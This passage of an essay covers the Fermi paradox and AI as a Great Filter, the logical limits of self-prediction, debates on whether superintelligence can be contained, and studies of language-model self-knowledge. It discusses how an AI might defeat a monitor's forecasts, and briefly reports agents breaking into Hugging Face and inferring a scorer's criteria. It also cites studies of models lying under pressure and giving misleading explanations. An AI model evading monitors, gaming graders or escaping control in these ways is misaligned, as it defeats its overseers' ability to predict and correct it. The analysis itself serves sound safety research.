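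The James Webb Space Telescope then observed two of those four. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that each star has a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it, too close for WISE to separate the two. They think similar galaxies could explain all seven original candidates. The team had expected few such coincidences, but it had applied its estimate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at long infrared wavelengths, and a star could be in that group because of a background galaxy.

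### Garrett and Bailey on AI as the filter

Some writers still think AI could be the Great Filter. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that civilisations develop superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and therefore last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio. Under Garrett's optimistic assumptions about life, one new civilisation appears in our galaxy every 100 years. Multiplying that rate by the lifetime gives only one or two communicating civilisations at any moment, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

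This explains the lack of radio signals much better than the lack of machines. At one civilisation every 100 years, our galaxy would have produced ten million in the last billion years. If one in a million had left behind an expanding AI, about ten AIs would have expanded, each with ample time to cross the galaxy. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy, and takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as further support for a filter. But Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that the activities of such a machine culture should be apparent too.

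Garrett has a more consistent scenario, in which AI weapons set off a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. That would leave nothing to expand, but to explain why we see no expanding AI, it would have to happen to nearly every such civilisation.

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) argues from instrumental convergence that intelligent machines would compete for resources. Bailey suggests that the filter might be an alien AI that moves through space and kills any biological rivals that reveal themselves, but acknowledges that there is no astronomical evidence for this. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the argument behind it, because a machine seeking resources would not need to wait for a signal before taking a planet. To explain the empty sky, Bailey's account needs the further assumption that the machine is quiet, very fast or still far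 away.

### An AI in its first years

These searches look for energy use far beyond anything on Earth. The Dyson spheres suspected around those red stars would have given off roughly 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about a million billion times as much as a one-gigawatt data centre. An AI could take over a company, or kill everyone on its planet, long before any of these surveys could detect it from another star.

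The time scales also differ. An empty sky is weak evidence about what machines do over millions of years after escaping all control, while people monitoring an AI agent need to know what it will do this week. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without trying to expand into space. Even if no AI in the galaxy ever spread beyond its home planet, any of them could have escaped its makers' control in its first year.

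## Why no agent can predict itself completely

An AI that intends to stay out of its makers' control has to predict its own behaviour, but logic and physics limit such predictions for every agent, however intelligent. These limits rule out much less than people often think.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose the office agent will decide at noon whether to rent extra computers. It has a program that predicts its decisions, and its instructions are to consult the program and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

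1. At 11:50 the agent runs the predictor on a full description of itself, including the instruction to do the opposite.
2. If the predictor outputs "rent", the agent does not rent, so the prediction is wrong.
3. If the predictor outputs "don't rent", the agent rents, so the prediction is wrong again.
4. If there is no output by noon, the agent does whatever it does by default, and the predictor has stayed silent or will be too late.

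An agent can make even a better predictor wrong by reading the prediction and doing the opposite. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given the prediction "red". Unlimited information, time and computing power would not help the predictor, because the box still receives the forecast before it acts.

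Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be laid out as a table with a row for every possible predictor and a column for each agent built to defy one of them. Each cell contains that predictor's forecast for that agent. Agent 1 does the opposite of the first entry in row 1, agent 2 does the opposite of the second entry in row 2, and so on down the diagonal. Every predictor is therefore wrong about the agent built to defy it, though it could still be right about all the others.

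The agent also has to defy the forecast. An agent can respond to a forecast about a yes-or-no choice in four ways: always choose yes, always choose no, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last makes every forecast wrong. Most agents have no reason to defy forecasts about themselves, although an AI that wanted to evade a monitor might.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. If the universe is deterministic, meaning that its laws and present state allow only one future, such an intelligence could foresee everything.

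Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine inside the universe could fully predict itself, even under the laws of classical physics. One of his arguments was that a machine cannot keep a complete description of itself, because it would also have to describe the act of describing. The narrator of *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem, because he spent a year writing about the first day of his life. Popper also argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. That argument is weaker, because a machine could respond to such a statement with an error message, which would be easy to predict. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of a later book by Popper, accepts as reasonable his claim that no calculator can predict its own future.

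In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay considered a scientist who can read a woman's entire brain and predict her next choice. The prediction may be right as long as she never hears it. If she hears and believes it, the new belief changes her brain, and the scientist's description is out of date. The scientist could allow for this and give her a prediction that will be right if she believes it, but then it may be wrong if she doesn't. MacKay concluded that no forecast of her choice has an unconditional claim on her belief until she has made up her mind. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, finds a modal fallacy in the argument, a confusion about what is necessarily true, but thinks a restated version succeeds.

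MacKay seems to go too far in thinking this made people free in a real sense, because Ismael's box also makes every forecast it receives false, and nobody would say the box has free will.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that an agent can defeat a prediction of its choice even if nobody tells it the prediction. The agent knows what data the predictor has, works out what the predictor will conclude, and does something else. To do this, the agent must care more about being unpredictable than about which option it gets, and must finish its calculations before it has to choose.

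David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected in 1966 that this last condition hides a race between the agent and the predictor. The agent has to finish working out the predictor's forecast and the predictor the agent's choice, but each calculation includes the other. A fast enough agent could defy any given predictor, and a fast enough predictor could forecast any given agent's choice, but the two cannot both succeed against each other.

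Takács goes further than Scriven and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This is right if scientific determinism means, as Popper used the term, that someone inside the universe could predict everything. But the future may still be fixed. When a predictor meets Ismael's box, the laws of nature may already determine that the predictor will output "red" and the box will flash green. Ismael adds a physical reason why nobody inside the universe could be Laplace's intelligence. In Newton's physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete, because something missing from it could always interfere, and nobody inside the universe can establish that their list is complete.

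### Turing, Rice and Wolpert

In 1936 Alan Turing used a diagonal argument to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

Suppose such a program, H, existed, and that it always finished and was always right. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to find out whether *p* would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is about what D itself will do, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

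In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose we had a method for deciding whether any given program prints the prime numbers. To find out whether some program *p* stops, we could write a new program that runs *p* without showing its output and then prints the primes. The new program prints them only if *p* stops, so our method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. We can still check whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, or run it to see whether it stops within a thousand steps.

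Both theorems apply to a machine that rewrites itself. Omohundro expected such a machine to study each change carefully, but no method can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the new program would still pursue the old goal. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) also connects the halting problem to the difficulty of surviving indefinitely while modifying oneself. A machine could avoid this problem by making only the changes it can prove safe, but it would then reject some good ones.

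Turing's and Rice's proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that doesn't depend on how a device works. In his framework, a device is anything with a setting and a yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a variable if, for each value the variable could have, some setting guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the variable has that value.

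Suppose device A can infer device B's answer and B can infer A's. Then A has a setting, for the question "Is B's answer yes?", that makes its answer the same as B's. B has a setting, for the question "Is A's answer no?", that makes its answer the opposite of A's. If we can choose the two settings independently, we can choose both at once. A's answer must then be both the same as B's and the opposite of it, which is impossible. So two devices whose settings can be chosen independently can never each infer the other.

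The same reasoning shows that no device can infer everything about itself. To infer its own answer, it would need a setting at which that answer was its own opposite, which is impossible. But Wolpert's definition of inference requires a guarantee for every possible value, so an AI and its monitor could each be right about the other nearly all the time without either meeting the definition.

### Size, time and a five-dollar bill

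*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his mind, and can play without thinking about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, but every real person and AI is an embedded agent, like Emmy.

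Emmy's model of herself has a similar limit. An agent with *n* bits of memory can be in any of 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and it takes *n* bits to record which one. A complete record would fill the agent's memory and leave no room to work out what happens next. An agent can still know its own rules, just as programs called quines can print their own complete text. An agent whose memory is mostly empty or repetitive could also store a compressed record of its state, but no compression method can shorten every possible state.

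Time also limits prediction. Suppose a predictor were always right about every agent that decides within an hour, and never took more than 59 minutes. A contrary agent could run the predictor, do the opposite of what it predicted and still decide within the hour, so the predictor would be wrong about that agent. Any predictor that is right about all such agents must therefore sometimes take about as long as they do. An agent gains nothing by simulating every step of its own thinking to foresee its decision, because the simulation would have to include itself. However, some programs are much easier to predict than to run. For example, we can tell immediately that a program written to count to a trillion and then print "done" will print "done".

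Even accurate self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five would bring more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the five.

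The trouble comes from the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." If the agent proved this statement, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, the agent can therefore prove the statement itself. It does so and takes the five.

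No sensible person would choose this way, and a designer could build the agent differently, but the example shows that an agent needs some way to think about what would happen if it did something it knows it will not do. Demski and Garrabrant regard how to do this as an open problem.

### A test case: Dual Computational Horizons

These results rule out a method that works for every program, every question or every state, but they don't rule out a correct prediction about a particular agent on a particular matter. People often overlook this distinction when they apply the theorems to AI.

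Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, published in December 2025, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. It gives a formula for the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast's error exceeds a set tolerance:

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the initial error, $\delta$ is the tolerance, $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, and $C$ is a constant. If the tolerance is a thousand times $C\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5 per day, the horizon is about 14 days.

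Ganguly's main proposition is that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute its own prediction horizon "for arbitrary deterministic environments" of this kind. That is plausible, because some physical systems can imitate any computer, so questions about their long-term behaviour can be as hard as the halting problem. But Ganguly concludes more broadly that "in general" no such agent can determine its own maximal prediction limit, and suggests that this may help explain why long chains of reasoning inevitably degrade. However, an agent that knows $\lambda$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ for one system can use Ganguly's formula to put a limit on its horizon for that system.

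The proof is also only a sketch. Ganguly argues that the agent would have to simulate the system forever, as in the halting problem, but does not show how one could use the horizon to determine whether a given program stops. If errors grow as the formula assumes, the agent does not need to simulate anything beyond $T$. Ganguly also claims that, because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one must be unable to prove some true statement about its own accuracy. An infinite number of agents doesn't guarantee this, and we could infer little about the others from one such agent.

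### Predicting an AI from outside

An agent can defy a forecast only if it knows or can work out what the forecast is, so outside observers have an advantage in predicting it. Developers can run a copy of an AI in a sandbox, watch what it does, and keep the result from the original. This takes as much computing power as running the AI, and it works only if the test closely matches the real situation.

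Scriven's argument shows how the advantage can disappear. An AI that knows how its monitor works might reconstruct the forecast, much as OpenAI's agents used a research paper to guess how a scorer would judge them. If it can't, it can still choose at random among *n* options, which Scriven notes would cut an observer's chance of predicting the choice to one in *n*. But an AI with a goal would seldom want to choose at random, since most options would usually serve the goal badly.

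*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that computability theory rules out reliable containment. If a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people, it could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program *p*, someone could write a new program that runs *p* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *p* stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether *p* stops. The published version (2021) says that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

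*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that developers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. It notes that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Similarly, nobody has a procedure for proving or refuting every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also, in principle, build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

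Alfonseca and colleagues gave the best answer to this in advance. They argued that an AI that could deal with epidemics or poverty would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input, whereas engineers can formally verify only restricted kinds of program. This is a good reason to expect proofs about such an AI to be hard, but it doesn't show that they are impossible, because an AI that could run any program need not run dangerous ones. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and that we don't call people unpredictable in principle.

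The impossibility result also depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count an AI as containable only if a control would stop it whenever it was going to harm people and let it act in all other cases. A more cautious control could block every action that it had not proved harmless. No theorem rules out such a control, but it would block some harmless actions too. Engineers would have to determine whether it allowed enough for the AI to be useful.

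One of their own examples shows how much people can achieve without a general method. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. No procedure can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2016, nobody had yet proved that the last 40 or so five-state machines would run forever. By 2024, an online collaboration had determined which five-state machines stop and had checked the proof by computer.

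Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, and the same computation may be harmless on an isolated laptop but dangerous on a computer that controls a power station. Fox's finding weakens the argument about intelligence more than the one about harm, because the argument about harm has a separate proof based on the halting problem.

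In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that Alfonseca and colleagues proved less than they claimed, and try to show that even a single highly intelligent system would escape prediction. Anyone who wants to ensure that an AI is safe has to predict whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. They call this the prediction problem and consider it more fundamental than alignment. Their argument has two premises:

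1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a method could prove that a sufficiently intelligent AI was safe, the AI could use the method to predict the result of its own deliberation.

It would follow that no such method exists. The first premise rests on the intuition that an agent has to go through the reasons for and against something to find out where they lead. The agent could instead try to work out its decision from a complete description of its brain, but that would take far more computing than deciding.

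Another problem with this argument is that an agent can predict one thing about itself without predicting everything. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will cook, but they can be sure that they will not poison their guests. Similarly, a proof of safety would have to establish only that the AI will not act unsafely, not which safe action it will take. The AI could learn this without causing a problem, unless it was inclined to defy forecasts.

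Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a sufficiently open-minded AI might deliberate about whether to harm people, and then nobody could separate the safe part of its behaviour from the rest. They concede that their argument does not cover probable predictions, but they think the stakes are too high to rely on these without provable margins of error. Their warning is fair for any AI whose safety depends entirely on what it concludes.

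But safety can also depend on what the AI is able to do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that outside controls would help, citing a theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that a controller would have to be about as complex as the AI and might be as dangerous. That may be true of a controller that has to respond to everything the AI does, but a simple limit doesn't have to model the AI. If the office agent can't get or spend money, its manager can predict that it won't rent more computers, whatever it decides at noon.

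## What partial self-prediction can achieve

An agent can make any yes-or-no forecast wrong by reading it and doing the opposite, but a probability forecast is harder to defeat. Suppose the predictor gives the office agent a probability that it will rent extra computers at noon. The agent rents if the figure is below 50%, does not rent if it is above 50%, and tosses a coin if it is exactly 50%. A forecast of 30% makes the agent certain to rent, and a forecast of 80% makes it certain not to, so both are wrong. A forecast of 50% is correct, because the coin toss gives the agent an even chance of renting.

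### Forecasts that make themselves true

A fixed point is a value that a process leaves unchanged. Here the process turns a forecast into the agent's actual chance of renting once it has read that forecast, and 50% is the only fixed point. If an agent's response changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one fixed point must exist. On a square graph of the response against the forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The defiant agent's response jumps from 100% to 0%, and it has a fixed point only because the agent tosses a coin when the forecast is 50%. If the agent always rented at 50% instead, no forecast would be correct.

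*Reflective Oracles* (2015) extends this idea from one agent to all programs. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can query. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns "yes" if the probability is higher than *p* and "no" if it is lower. If the two are equal, its answer may be random.

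Suppose a program asks this about itself with *p* at 50%, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". Always returning "yes" would be wrong, because the program would then never output 1. The oracle would also be wrong if it always returned "no", since the program would always output 1. But if it returns "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to choose at random. With *p* at 30%, the oracle would have to return "yes" 70% of the time.

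Programs can query the oracle about each other in circles, so it isn't obvious that the oracle can do this for every program at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that it can, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers processes that allow a range of results. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because if a program might run forever, the oracle may count the missing probability toward either output, and its answers need not reveal whether the program stops.

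No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. But *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could approach their answers through a series of guesses. It would have no general way of knowing when its guesses were close enough.

Some agents have several fixed points. An agent that takes whichever of two actions is forecast as more likely, and tosses a coin when the forecast is 50%, has three: 0%, 50% and 100%. *Predictors as Agents*, an online post, gives the example of Bob, who suspects his colleague Alice and asks an AI what she will do. If the AI predicts she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does. If it predicts she will support him, he makes peace and she does.

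If such an AI gives one self-fulfilling outcome a probability of 70% and the other 30%, it will see them in roughly those proportions. Training it to match what it sees therefore gives it no reason to steer events towards whichever outcome is easier to predict. The post originally argued that it would do so, but its author later concluded that this was wrong.

### Beliefs about future beliefs

An agent that keeps learning also has to forecast what it will believe later. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues published a method for this called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it finds more proofs.

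The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Imaginary traders, each a reasonably fast program, buy and sell these tickets every day. The method has to set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices didn't reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader would exploit it, so in the long run the prices must reflect every such pattern.

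Some of those patterns concern the prices themselves. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents today, but the method's own forecasts of next month's price average 75 cents. A trader could buy now, sell next month, and do the same with other tickets. To prevent this, the agent's probability today has to be close to the average probability it expects to hold later. It may expect to move from 60% to either 90% or 30% with equal chances, but it cannot expect to become more confident on average. The agent also comes to trust its later probabilities. If all it learned about a statement was that it would later assign the statement a probability of at least 90%, it would assign about 90% or more now.

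Logical induction handles defiance much as a reflective oracle does. Suppose a statement is true only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Over a long series of such statements, the prices approach 50 cents, and the method cannot reliably determine whether each price is above or below 50 cents.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody knows a useful limit on how long that is. The method is also extremely slow, because each day it searches exhaustively for prices consistent with how the traders will respond to them. It shows that a computable agent can have sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs, but no practical AI could use it.

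### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a cleverer successor is meant to find actions the AI hasn't thought of. So it tries to prove the general claim that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

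Löb's theorem, which led another agent to choose five dollars over ten, prevents this. If $T$ is the set of axioms, $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the theorem is:

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{then } T\vdash\varphi$$

For any particular action, the AI can prove "if the successor proves this action safe, it is safe" only if it can already prove the action safe. If it could prove that conditional for every action, it could prove every action safe, including poisoning the office. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

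The AI could avoid the obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker successor, and over many generations the AI would gradually lose the ability to prove things. The AI could also stop requiring proof. Mathematicians trust colleagues who use the same axioms without first proving that those axioms never lead to false conclusions. Logical induction allows a similar, approximate trust. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead of proving that an AI is ethical.

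Small risks accepted at each step add up. If each upgrade had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of corruption over 500 upgrades would be about 39%. The obstacle therefore matters most to a system that plans to improve itself many times while keeping the same goal. It doesn't directly constrain current language models, which don't require proofs before they act.

### Agents that learn to predict their own actions

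Two recent theories start from AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and uses its observations to update these probabilities. It then searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected reward.

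In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced the search through plans with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the same aim as AIXI, to collect as much discounted reward as possible. It considers many policies that it might be following and weights each one by how well it fits the agent's own past actions. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

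Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ is a possible action, $\xi$ is the agent's forecast of its environment and $\zeta$ is its forecast of its own later actions. $Q$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes $a$ now and then acts as $\zeta$ predicts.

If the office agent worked this way and expected to waste any computers it rented, renting would look like a bad idea. If it then used its existing machines better than it had predicted, its forecast of itself would improve, and renting would begin to look worthwhile. Self-AIXI improves through many small steps like this instead of planning everything at once.

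Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it gains experience. The proof assumes that the possibilities Self-AIXI considers include its real environment and its own policy. It also requires a condition called "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that no single action the agent might try leaves it much further from the best achievable reward than the action it actually takes. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

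Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that separation. Its agent forms beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions together with everything else. The agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

This matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* is above about 71%. It still aims for its own reward, but it treats its choice as evidence about what the copy will do. Supporters of causal decision theory reply that its choice doesn't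 cause the copy's choice, so it should defect whatever *q* is.

The main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning the agent gives the real universe some probability from the start. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions then become accurate, and that several such agents settle into behaviour that is nearly the best response to their own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never try. The assumption is hard to satisfy, because each agent's hypotheses must include other agents that are reasoning about it. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, so this agent can't run on a real computer either.

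Copies of one language model are an obvious example of similar agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on the same model but still relied on a message board, so they evidently did not coordinate by self-prediction alone.

### Misjudging one's later self

An agent can plan badly if it expects its later actions to be worse than they will be. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks later, and any other sequence loses.

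Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose at random, and someone then uses it as a player by having it predict what a winner would do. Among random players, one in eight wins by picking three diamonds, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. Two thirds of winners therefore start with a heart, so the model does too, two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The model usually avoids this opening, even though it is the best one, because its predictions wrongly assume that it would make its later choices at random.

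Training the model on its own games would help, but more data from the same random players would not. The model starts with a diamond 33% of the time before retraining, 50% after one round, 67% after two and 80% after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to the best policy in the limit. They also describe models that wrongly treat their own actions as evidence. For example, a model may guess that "Maxwell" wrote a paper and then, once the guess is part of its input, treat it as certain. Developers already train language models on their own outputs, which should reduce both problems.

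Self-modification can turn small mistakes into large ones. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent able to rewrite itself would keep its goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent sometimes picks an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best. If it can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and has a discount rate of γ, the most it could be losing by step *t*, measured from that step onwards, is about

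$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 in total from any point on. The possible loss is 0.01 at first, about 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. The loss can grow this much because a loss of 1 at step 45 counts for less than 0.01 to the agent at the start. So the agent could accept a change that will ruin it later, because the harm looks smaller than its usual margin of error.

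Other flaws do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent has slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discounting, but always picks the best action according to them. It loses no more by modifying itself than it would lose without doing so, because it would reject any change that looked even slightly worse to it. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself at will and that nobody corrects it. An imperfect agent might modify itself for years without harm, but it could not guarantee this in advance.

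### Do language models know themselves best?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers, and found that they did better than other models trained on the same data. This suggested that a model has some access to itself that outsiders lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later objection, that models are better at predicting similar models and every model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers or the other's. The other model predicted these effects just as well as the model giving the answers did.

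*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points to a further difficulty. It reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to have random preferences, and the models' later reports correlated with these preferences at about 0.5. However, the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they then recalled without observing how they made each choice.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found evidence of self-knowledge in models that had no special training for it. They asked ten models to predict, without reasoning first, things like a particular word in their next answer or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The models named the right word 38% to 60% of the time. Across all the tasks, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), though the objection about similarity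 applies here too.

The broadest test of self-prediction, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), used nine evaluations of conduct such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. It measured how often 12 models did these things in different situations and correlated the results with the models' predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match between predicted and measured patterns, and 0 would mean no relation.

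| Information available | The model predicting itself | Alternative prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asking the model about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, from another model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asking the model about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, from other models' predictions about themselves |
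| How other models behaved | Not tested | 0.53, from the average of their behaviour |

Asking a model about itself never gave better predictions than asking about AI in general or asking somebody else, although the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a typical AI agent. The strongest models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at self-prediction than the smaller ones.

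Part of the reason is that models behave alike in many situations, so there is often little distinctive about a model to know. But even in some tests where the models differed a great deal, they predicted their own behaviour poorly. People with records of similar models might therefore predict an AI's behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than the AI itself could.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking 18 models to explain their decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. They showed another model one of these decisions and asked it to predict what the first model would decide in a similar case. It made 11% to 37% fewer errors when it also read the first model's explanation, depending on which model had written it. Explanations by other models that had reached the same decision helped less,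 even when those models were stronger.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

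These findings can be reconciled, because Mayne and colleagues asked about a single decision, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about averages over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent its likely response to a prompt while processing that prompt, but does not represent its average behaviour anywhere in a single pass. If so, asking a model why it did something is more useful than asking what it would generally do.

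### Predicting success and time

Models have also been poor judges of whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost nothing, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, accepted about half and made a profit. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. An AI that takes risks to gather resources would lose resources by making this kind of error.

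Finishing the work doesn't necessarily help a model judge whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was right.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
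| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than later ones, perhaps because a wrong solution that looks plausible raises the estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer models succeed far more often, so the overconfidence may be smaller now.

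*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared 20 models on six benchmarks. After adjusting for differences in overall ability, it found that when one model was confident about a question and another was not, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because some models solved the problem before stating whether they could, which is a good way to predict an answer but saves no work.

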